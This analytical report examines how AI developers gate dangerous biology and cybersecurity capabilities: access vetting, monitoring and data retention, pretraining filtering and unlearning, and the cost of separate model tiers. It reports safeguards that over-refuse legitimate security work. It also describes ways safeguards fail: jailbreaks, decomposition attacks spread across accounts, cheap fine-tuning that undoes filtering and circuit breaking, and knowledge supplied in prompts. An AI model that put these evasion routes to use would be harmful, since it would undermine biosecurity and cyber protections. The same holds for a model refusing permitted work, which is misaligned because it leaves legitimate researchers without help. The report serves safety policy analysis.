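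A model can become more cautious without becoming less useful, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two tests a few weeks apart, and it still answered nearly all the safe ones. Over roughly the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name, so these scores go out of date quickly.

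Companies' models differ in what they refuse, and this weakens any one company's access programme. A person whom Anthropic turns away can ask the same question elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should have refused, and someone who tried the right six models could get answers to 388. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts.

The programmes may still be useful, because the test recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether it was correct. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight ones, and a vague or mistaken protocol from one of them may be much less useful than an accurate one from a leading model. SecureBio also asked its questions directly, so someone using a jailbreak might get more out of the cautious models than these results suggest.

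### How biology differs from cybersecurity

Access programmes for biology can rely on the supervision that institutions already provide, but they also depend on its quality, which varies between institutions. Biologists who handle dangerous material usually work in an institution, with a funder, a laboratory and a biosafety officer who reviews risky experiments. A security researcher, by contrast, can work alone with a laptop and prove their skill with a certificate or public credit for finding a flaw.

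Mistakes in biology can also be harder to undo, because nobody can recall a contagious virus after releasing it. When a defender uses AI to find a flaw in a program, its developer can often send a fix to every user. A weakness in the human immune system can't be fixed this way. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be remarkably fast for a vaccine, but an infection could spread around the world in that time.

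Security teams can use early access to patch flaws, but biologists have to use it to build defenses that work against a range of possible threats, such as better detection systems and faster vaccine production. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* therefore combines trusted access for defenders with work on medical treatments and other protections.

Dangerous knowledge also stays dangerous longer in biology than in cybersecurity. Help finding an old software flaw like Log4Shell is of little use to attackers today, but a method for making a virus more transmissible could remain dangerous for decades. Developers therefore have less reason to relax a biology restriction just because time has passed.

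An attacker with a design for a pathogen must still obtain the materials and make it, whereas a working software exploit can be used at once. *BioTIER* cites a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 chatbots. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that they helped with some steps. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the work. Models have also improved greatly since then.

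Obtaining materials involves another check. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can screen both the order and the customer. If the sequence looks harmless, good practice is to confirm that the customer belongs to a suitable institution. If it resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company examines the project too. Carter and Butchello say it often asks for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from the biosafety officer. Those checks are stricter than any in NTI's framework, even at level 4.

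Screening could stop someone who has already got a dangerous design from a chatbot, but AI can make screening less effective. Biological AI tools can rewrite a toxin's sequence so that it no longer resembles the original but may still work. Microsoft tested screening methods against such disguised sequences in a study published in *Science*. It then worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, to put some of the study's data and tools behind tiered access, because they could help people evade screening. Fourth Eon is trying to catch disguised sequences by screening for what a sequence does instead of only what it looks like.

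Anthropic says that getting materials is becoming less of an obstacle because DNA synthesis costs less, kits are standardised and basic laboratory equipment is easy to obtain. Screening is still valuable as a second layer of protection, but it doesn't justify leaving access to the AI capabilities unrestricted.

### Scientists without a large institution

The main objection to these programmes is that they slow public health research and favour scientists who are already well supported. During an outbreak, a laboratory may need an answer before anyone has reviewed its application. A pharmaceutical company probably already has background checks and someone in charge of insider threats. A small laboratory studying Lassa fever in Nigeria may have neither, although its work could matter more to people at risk from the disease.

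Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. DNA companies face the same problem when they vet customers.

The companies have tried to address parts of the objection. Rosalind Biodefense is free and accepts applications from anywhere, and CEPI's access is meant to support work on epidemics, including the Ebola outbreak under way when the programme launched. Anthropic usually redirects a flagged biology question to an Opus model, so an unapproved researcher may still get a useful answer. It also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These help people who can't afford Claude but don't lift any of its biology safeguards.

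Carter and Butchello have a stronger reply for specialised tools. Published weights are of little use to a laboratory that lacks the computers or programming skills to run them, so an API with an easy interface could reach more scientists than an open download, even if some had to register first. This argument doesn't apply to chatbots, which were easy to use before anyone added an access programme.

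Flexible rules would also help. NTI's framework lets a host accept a reasonable explanation from someone who can't offer the usual evidence of belonging to the scientific community, and one person interviewed for it wanted a human reviewer, not an automated check, to make these decisions. Such review takes staff time that small tool developers lack. OpenAI and Anthropic can provide it more easily, but Trusted Access for Biology still requires a verifiable organisation, so an independent scientist can't apply.

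## How well can a provider tell who should be admitted?

OpenAI's biology programme requires a verifiable organisation, so in effect it treats a scientist's employer as a sign of trustworthiness. Providers can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they all depend on signs like this one. Most of the public evidence about how well these signs work comes from the cybersecurity programmes.

### Identity, affiliation, purpose and authority

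A provider might check who an applicant is, which organisation they belong to, what they intend to do, or whether they have authority over the system or material involved. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others. For example, an applicant who really does work for a security firm may plan to attack a network that nobody has asked the firm to test.

| Fact | Evidence that bears on it | What remains unknown |
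|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, a live selfie, a company's registration number | Whether the person is honest |
| Affiliation | A work email address, the employer's confirmation, an entry in a professional register | Whether the employer knows about the work |
| Purpose | A project description, publications, past reports of software flaws | What the person will do after approval |
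| Authority | A client's contract, the system owner's permission, a biosafety officer's approval | Whether the person will stay within the permission |

Identity is the easiest to check, because a government has already linked the person's face to a name. People who apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as individuals must show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, which makes a stolen document harder to use. Wybitul suggests that outside verification companies confirm affiliation by checking an applicant's work email and asking an authorised representative of the organisation. That confirmation goes out of date when the person changes jobs.

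Authority is harder to check because it can change with every job. A penetration tester may have permission to attack a client's network in May but not in June. Anthropic asks companies' in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. Applicants can sometimes prove their authority technically. When they link a cloud account, for example, Anthropic has them run a command to show that they administer it. A provider could ask for similar proof before a model attacks a server, though it would have to do so for every new target.

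An applicant's purpose is the hardest thing to verify, because it depends on their intentions and can change after approval. A dishonest applicant can submit the same project description as an honest one, and a purpose typed into a prompt is even weaker evidence. Providers therefore look at what applicants have done before.

AppSec Santa, a newsletter that one security researcher runs, describes how the researcher got access through an early version of Anthropic's programme. The researcher asked Claude to explain how a piece of malware stole login tokens, and a safeguard blocked the request. The researcher then applied for access, citing published analyses of the malware, and got approval the same day. Claude then answered the same question. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, also relied on public work when applying (*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

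A public record of defensive work is a good reason to expect an applicant to do more of it. But newcomers don't have such a record, and a trusted employee with an excellent one may still decide to misuse their access.

OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This affects how much risk is worth taking to admit someone, but it doesn't help OpenAI spot dishonest applicants.

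### An illustrative example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. These numbers are invented because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

The check admits 10 malicious users and turns away 4,995 legitimate ones. Only about 1 in 9,500 of the people it admits is malicious, but it turns away about 55 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops. This happens because legitimate applicants are so much more common that even a small error rate affects thousands of them.

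Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do. Suppose access is worth $1,000 to each legitimate user, and every admitted attacker does the same amount of damage, *H*. Admitting everyone produces a net benefit of $99.9 million − 100*H*. With the check, the net benefit is $94.905 million − 10*H*, so the check is better than admitting everyone once *H* exceeds $55,500.

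The provider could also use a stricter check that stops 99% of attackers but rejects 30% of legitimate applicants. The best policy then changes as the damage increases:

| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Attackers admitted | Best when each attacker does damage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 99,900 | 100 | Less than $55,500 |
| Original check | 94,905 | 10 | $55,500 to about $2.8 million |
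| Stricter check | 69,930 | 1 | About $2.8 million to $70 million |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | More than about $70 million |

If one attacker could cause a billion dollars of damage, even the stricter check would admit too many attackers. Helping someone start an epidemic could do far more harm. This is a reason to withhold the most dangerous biological material from nearly everyone, as SecureBio recommends, while using a looser check for malware analysis.

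In practice, *H* should include only the damage that access makes possible, so it is smaller if the attacker could get the same help from another company's model. The example also leaves out repeat applications. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, more than half of attackers would be admitted within seven attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same weak evidence would probably fail again, but a provider that keeps no record of past rejections makes its check much weaker.

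### What has to happen after admission

A better application process wouldn't stop people who use a restricted model without applying for it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems.

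Thieves can also take over the accounts of approved users. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that these are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. For example, if an account that normally reviews code in one office suddenly starts developing exploits at night, the provider can see the change only if it knows what the account usually does.

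Stronger account security reduces how often access is stolen and how long stolen access remains useful. Anthropic's Defense Access tier currently requires API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, to expire within seven days. It will stop accepting API keys altogether on 15 December 2026. Anthropic can enforce these rules through its own software, but it relies on the applicant's word for other precautions, such as background checks on staff.

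Limits on scope reduce what an approved user can do. OpenAI forbids customers to share or resell their access and tells them to keep it separate from products their own customers use. It makes an exception for approved security companies, which can use the restricted models in their products and services. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the security company keeps control of the model and agrees the boundaries of each job with its customer. This leaves OpenAI with fewer organisations to vet, but it depends on those companies to choose their customers and supervise the work.

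If these measures fail, the provider can revoke access. The user keeps any exploit already saved, so revocation helps most when the provider notices misuse quickly. OpenAI also uses its contract to make customers more careful. A customer must cover other people's claims for damage if someone misuses its access credentials, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. This gives an established company a strong reason to watch its staff, but it would hardly worry someone who had signed up under a false name.

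### Monitoring and zero data retention

Zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs, conflicts with monitoring. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want it because their prompts contain confidential information. A classifier can still check each exchange before the provider discards it, but it can miss a decomposition attack spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it could look for such attacks.

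Many regulated customers found the new policy hard to accept. Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. The customer therefore has to find staff to investigate the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

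This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them too. It works much less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a front company would receive the warnings about its own activity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores the warnings. The system therefore makes it more important to vet the organisation properly at the start.

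OpenAI is developing a different system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the prompts or responses behind it. The signal could alert OpenAI to a malicious customer, but OpenAI would have to decide what to do without seeing the evidence. An innocent customer might have to reveal confidential work to show that it had done nothing wrong.

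As of early December 2026, Anthropic hadn't made available the system meant to replace the 30-day record. Until it does, cybersecurity customers with an exemption from data retention can use Mythos 5.2 without either one.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many people apply to their access programmes, what share they approve, how many rejections they later reverse, how many approved users they remove, or how often approved users misuse their access. Without these figures, outsiders can't redo the calculation above with real numbers.

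The figures for approvals are rough. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June 2026. The thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that OpenAI mentioned in April were planned approvals. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to "a small number of approved customers".

Waiting times vary widely. AppSec Santa got an answer from Anthropic in 3 hours and 27 minutes when the programme was new. Anthropic's current targets range from two days to two weeks or more, depending on the tier. For OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a guide to using OpenAI's coding tool, gives a typical wait of several business days. Some earlier applicants to OpenAI's programme reported waiting weeks.

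There is more evidence that safeguards block legitimate work, though little of it is systematic. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. Van de Meer triggered the safeguards several times while investigating an ordinary software bug. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a block. Van de Meer still thought the restriction was right and would have worried more if there were none.

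Approved users can still face these problems. In the OpenAI test where GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber answered only 57.3%. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents GPT-5.6-Cyber partly as a response to researchers' complaints about persistent refusals. Safeguards have occasionally interfered with the application process too. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* describes users whose accounts OpenAI's system wrongly flagged and who then couldn't complete the verification meant to fix the problem.

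Anthropic has also said it expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offered them an appeal form but gave no error rate.

The closest thing to a published figure on revocations is Anthropic's count of bans across all Claude accounts, which was 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. That percentage doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and most banned users don't file one. It is also weak evidence about vetted professionals, who are a tiny and unusual group of users.

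### How bank checks compare

Banks have been vetting customers for much longer, under "know your customer" rules. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an essay on Anthropic's safeguards, compares the Cyber Verification Program to these rules. A bank confirms a customer's identity before opening an account, then works out what activity is normal for that customer so that it can notice anything unusual.

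AI companies can copy banks' identity checks fairly easily, but learning what activity is normal for a customer is harder. A shop's bank account receives similar payments every week, but a security researcher's requests change with every job, and attacking a system may be the work the provider approved.

Banks miss a great deal of criminal activity despite decades of practice at vetting customers. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure is only an indirect measure of how well banks vet customers, because it also reflects the work of police and courts and leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering. For years, it had left most of its transactions outside its automated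 monitoring.

Banks' checks on customers also exclude honest people. Some banks avoid charities that work in war zones, for example, because a penalty could cost far more than the account would ever earn. AI companies have a similar incentive. A company whose model helps with a serious attack faces public blame and possibly lawsuits, while the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful rejection.

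Banks have some advantages that AI companies lack. The law requires them to check customers and report suspicious activity, and regulators can inspect their records. Money launderers tend to use accounts repeatedly, which gives a bank many chances to notice them. Authorities can sometimes freeze the money. An attacker may need a restricted model for only one exploit or laboratory protocol, and the provider can't take back what the model produced.

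## Does leaving knowledge out of training remove the capability?

Even perfect vetting wouldn't stop someone from jailbreaking the public version of a gated model. A separate model variant for the public solves this problem only if it lacks the restricted knowledge. Developers usually try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data.

### How data filtering works

To leave a subject out of training, the developer defines it, labels the documents that belong to it, decides how many of them to remove, and trains a model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They defined the subject by example, using 24,453 documents on topics such as dual-use virology. Because these documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, the researchers could publish most of their methods and results.

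To label the training data, they had a language model pick out terms typical of the examples. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the laboratory where O'Brien works. Searching for words takes little compute, so they could check more than 400 million documents. They kept the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to belong to the subject.

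Lowering the classifier's threshold for removing a document catches more documents that teach the subject, but also removes more useful science. For the final stage of training, a threshold of 50% removed 2% of the documents, while the threshold of about 1% that O'Brien and colleagues mostly used removed 5%. Rejecting every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier, removed 9.4%.

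They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data, and one on the unfiltered data for comparison. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for a training run.

Labelling can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six classifiers at Anthropic for finding material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, but it cost too much to run on everything, so they tried it as a second step after a much smaller classifier. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data, and the small classifier worked better alone. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike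 real training documents.

Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain two sentences of virology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. One method ignored the unwanted tokens when adjusting the model, and the other also replaced them with a blank marker. They removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. For the same loss of the model's medical ability, filtering tokens reduced its biology ability less than filtering documents did.

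### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

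| Filter | Multiple choice | Without seeing the alternatives | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Listed terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Listed terms, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder test. They stayed above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice test, perhaps because comparing the options gives clues. Their general abilities barely changed.

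Anthropic's result was weaker. Chen and colleagues reduced their model's score on dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove. They gave the model's size only as "medium" and didn't test whether further training would restore that knowledge.

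A filter that works on a small model might fail on a larger one that learns more from each document the filter missed. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects.

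A filtered variant still needs refusal training, because it should decline a question about bone cysts rather than answer with nonsense. After this step, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Unlearning is easier to reverse

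Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper than a new pretraining run. If it worked as well as filtering, a developer could make every tier's variant from one original model.

One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains a model to scramble its internal activity on text about the unwanted subject and to process other text normally. O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar method called circuit breaking. At first it suppressed the dangerous answers about as well as filtering did. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles that weren't chosen to teach biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't improve. This suggests that circuit breaking hid the knowledge but left it in the weights, whereas filtering kept most of it out.

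Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous subject itself is a harder test. Methods applied after training usually fail within several hundred steps, where each step is one update to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject.

That is a large improvement, but it isn't much of a financial barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100. Finding suitable text could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

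In later tests, filtering was also harder to reverse than unlearning, though the margin varied. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, reversing token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as reversing RMU, an unlearning method. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that the effects of filtering could be quite easy to undo. Their filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. They measured how well the model predicted medical text, an ability that may recover sooner than the ability to answer specific questions. That could explain part of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' result.

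Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Catching up then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training, instead of using active suppression, multiplied the amount by only about 1.5. Active suppression damaged biology somewhat more than filtering alone did, but it mostly affected medicine. Still, 2.1 million tokens is very little text for anyone who has the weights and access to a medical library.

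Fine-tuning matters most when someone can download or steal the weights. Customers who use a variant on the developer's servers can't change its weights unless the developer sells that service, so they can only rely on what they put in a prompt. A filtered variant could strongly restrict these customers even if an expert with the weights could undo the filtering in a day.

### Biological models trained without viruses

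Many specialised biological models have no such protection, because their developers publish the weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Because its developers planned to share the model openly, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, which designs proteins, removed viral data, along with some proteins belonging to organisms on a US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to the model's description, *esm3-sm-open-v1*.

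Excluding human viruses from Evo 2's training data worked as intended at first, leaving the model almost useless at predicting how mutations affect them. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that modest fine-tuning gave the model some of this ability. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was close to the score of a protein model that had been trained on viruses. What Evo 2 learned about some viruses carried over easily to close relatives, but much less to distant ones.

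Evo 2 already contained some of the information before it was fine-tuned. Wei and colleagues could use the model's internal activity at that stage to predict the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering. Low scores on a model's ordinary outputs therefore don't prove that filtering the training data has removed the capability.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a smaller recovery. They tested whether Evo 2 could recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, without ever showing it that virus. The original model did no better than guessing, which would score 0.5. After fine-tuning on other human viruses, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool.

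Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so they couldn't measure exactly how much the exclusion had reduced its performance. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning larger models cost more, but even the largest cost under $80.

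The filter's effect also varied across virus families. In one version of the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered model performed best on this family, so its performance there had the most room to fall. On a test of mutations, performance on some other families barely changed. A developer who looked only at the average might think the filter had worked on all viruses.

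Fine-tuning attacks take few resources partly because the data left out of training is public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that third parties can fine-tune a filtered model on whatever remains on the web. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't fully block them. Fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but coding agents can now do some of that work.

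### Getting around a filter without retraining

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. When they gave the filtered models a summary containing the answer, the models did well, because filtering hadn't removed their ability to use information in the prompt. A model with web search could find the same kind of information itself.

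O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model may add little. That is probably true for a simple fact, but less so when a novice needs help finding the right paper, understanding it and applying it to a failed experiment. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied answers, so a developer could combine it with filtering. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied answers.

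This weakness could be useful to a company that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users. A company could give everyone the same filtered model and give vaccine laboratories a virology library as well. A model that has to look up virology would probably be less useful to those laboratories than one that had learned it thoroughly.

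A stronger model might instead work out the missing facts from related knowledge. Filtering has a larger effect in larger models, which is evidence against this, and Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. But Maiwald and colleagues also found some evidence for it. After they fine-tuned their largest filtered model on permitted, non-viral data, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

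The leading models are far larger than the ones tested in these experiments, and they can reason at length and run calculations before they answer. The experiments mostly measured immediate predictions, so they don't show whether a leading model could reconstruct a subject filtered out of its training data, given hours to work.

### Virology facts and hacking skill

Filtering is most useful when a dangerous subject doesn't overlap too much with related subjects. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's models lost a little biology knowledge along with medicine. Cybersecurity probably overlaps with programming much more than dangerous virology does with the rest of biology.

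O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models easier to manipulate.

Much of dangerous virology is precise knowledge of this kind. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a particular mutation lets a virus escape an antibody. The result may appear in only a few papers, which a developer can remove from the training data while keeping the textbooks that explain antibodies. A model trained without those papers might guess the mutation, but someone would have to test the guess in a laboratory.

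A software flaw is different because the evidence for it is in the program. If a model understands what happens when someone enters more text than a program expects, it can find flaws in how programs handle such input without having read about hacking. It can then run the program to check, and try again within seconds if it was wrong. Removing that understanding would also hurt honest programmers, who need to recognise the same mistakes to avoid or fix them.

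The contrast between hacking and virology isn't absolute, since some hacking knowledge consists of specific facts that a filter could remove, such as published exploits for particular products. Some virology also depends on general biology, as the partial recovery from non-viral data suggests. None of the experiments described here filtered out hacking knowledge, so the argument still has to be tested directly.

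If it is right, a company could offer most customers a variant without dangerous virology knowledge, and they would hardly notice. But a variant that was bad at finding software flaws would probably also be bad at debugging and reviewing code, which many customers pay for.

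## What does a separate model for each tier cost?

A company that wants to keep virology out of its public model but still offer it to vaccine laboratories needs at least two models. It has to train the second one, then keep running, testing and updating it. It could instead pay for safeguards on a single model that everyone uses.

### Training and branching

If pretraining one model costs *C*, pretraining a separate model for each of *N* capability profiles costs *N* × *C*. A company that wants to offer every combination of *k* restricted subjects needs 2ᵏ profiles, so each new subject doubles the total cost.

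Branching is much cheaper. The company pretrains one base model on filtered data and offers it to the public. For each restricted profile, it then trains a copy of the base on the material that was filtered out. If the original run costs *C* and the extra training for each copy costs a share *b* of that, *N* profiles, including the public one, cost *C* + (*N* − 1) × *bC*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $1 billion and *b* is 1%. Five profiles could be a general one and four that each add one subject. Covering every combination of the four subjects would take 16 profiles.

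| Approach | Five profiles | Sixteen profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | $5 billion | $16 billion |
| Branching from one base | $1.04 billion | $1.15 billion |
| One gated model | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The 1% is a plausible guess. When Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters, the text on each restricted subject was about 0.25% the length of the general training text. Each branch needed more training than that because they also mixed some general text back in.

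The table leaves out the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. If this training costs $200 million and the company has to repeat it for every variant, five branched profiles cost $2.04 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for a gated model. The company could instead branch from the finished assistant, but teaching it a new subject might then disturb the behaviour it has already learned.

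### What leading models cost to train

A billion dollars is probably more than any known training run has cost, though perhaps not by much. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that training GPT-4 used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy. Training costs for leading models had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so they projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

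Growth since then looks slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million in 2023 dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, while the earlier trend would have put it at about $740 million. But leading companies disclose little about their training, so the database may be missing a more expensive run.

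These estimates are rough because of how researchers make them. The calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) is typical:

cost = (calculations in the run ÷ calculations a chip does per hour) × price of a chip for an hour

Chips in a training run do far fewer calculations per second than their advertised maximum. Denain and Wu assumed that chips at the two Chinese companies they studied reached 15–35% of that maximum in pretraining and cost $1.50–$3.00 an hour to rent. The highest cost these assumptions allow is nearly five times the lowest.

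Estimates like these cover only the final run, which is the part a company would repeat for each variant. Most of the computing in AI research goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs for released models. Training each of those models five times, once for each of five profiles, would have cost another $2 billion and raised its research computing bill by 40%. For MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese company that spends a larger share on final runs, the same choice would have raised the bill by about 90%.

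A handful of separate training runs seem affordable even for the largest models, although Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both call separate runs at that scale prohibitively expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Four extra runs at $400 million each would cost $1.6 billion, or about 4% of a year's spending at that rate. Fifteen extra runs would cost $6 billion, which would be much harder to justify for tiers with few customers.

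Chips and time may be harder to find than money. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times what the run used up. A company training five such models at once would need five times as much hardware, though it could reuse the chips afterwards. Training the models one after another requires no extra hardware but takes longer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so a company that waited for one extra run before launching could lose its lead.

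### Running a model that few people use

Chips must hold a model's weights in fast memory while they answer requests. All customers of a gated model can share the same copies, but a variant with different weights needs its own copies. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its model, each on 64 chips, and 0.5% of the traffic comes from a restricted tier. With a gated model, that tier uses the equivalent of five copies. A separate variant needs more, because the company serves customers from five regions and wants enough copies in each to handle busy periods and to keep going if a copy fails. If that takes four copies per region, the variant needs at least 20.

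At $2 an hour for each chip, a copy costs about $1.12 million a year. The restricted tier would therefore cost $22.4 million a year instead of $5.6 million, and each request would cost four times as much. The extra $16.8 million a year is more than the $10 million spent on training the branch.

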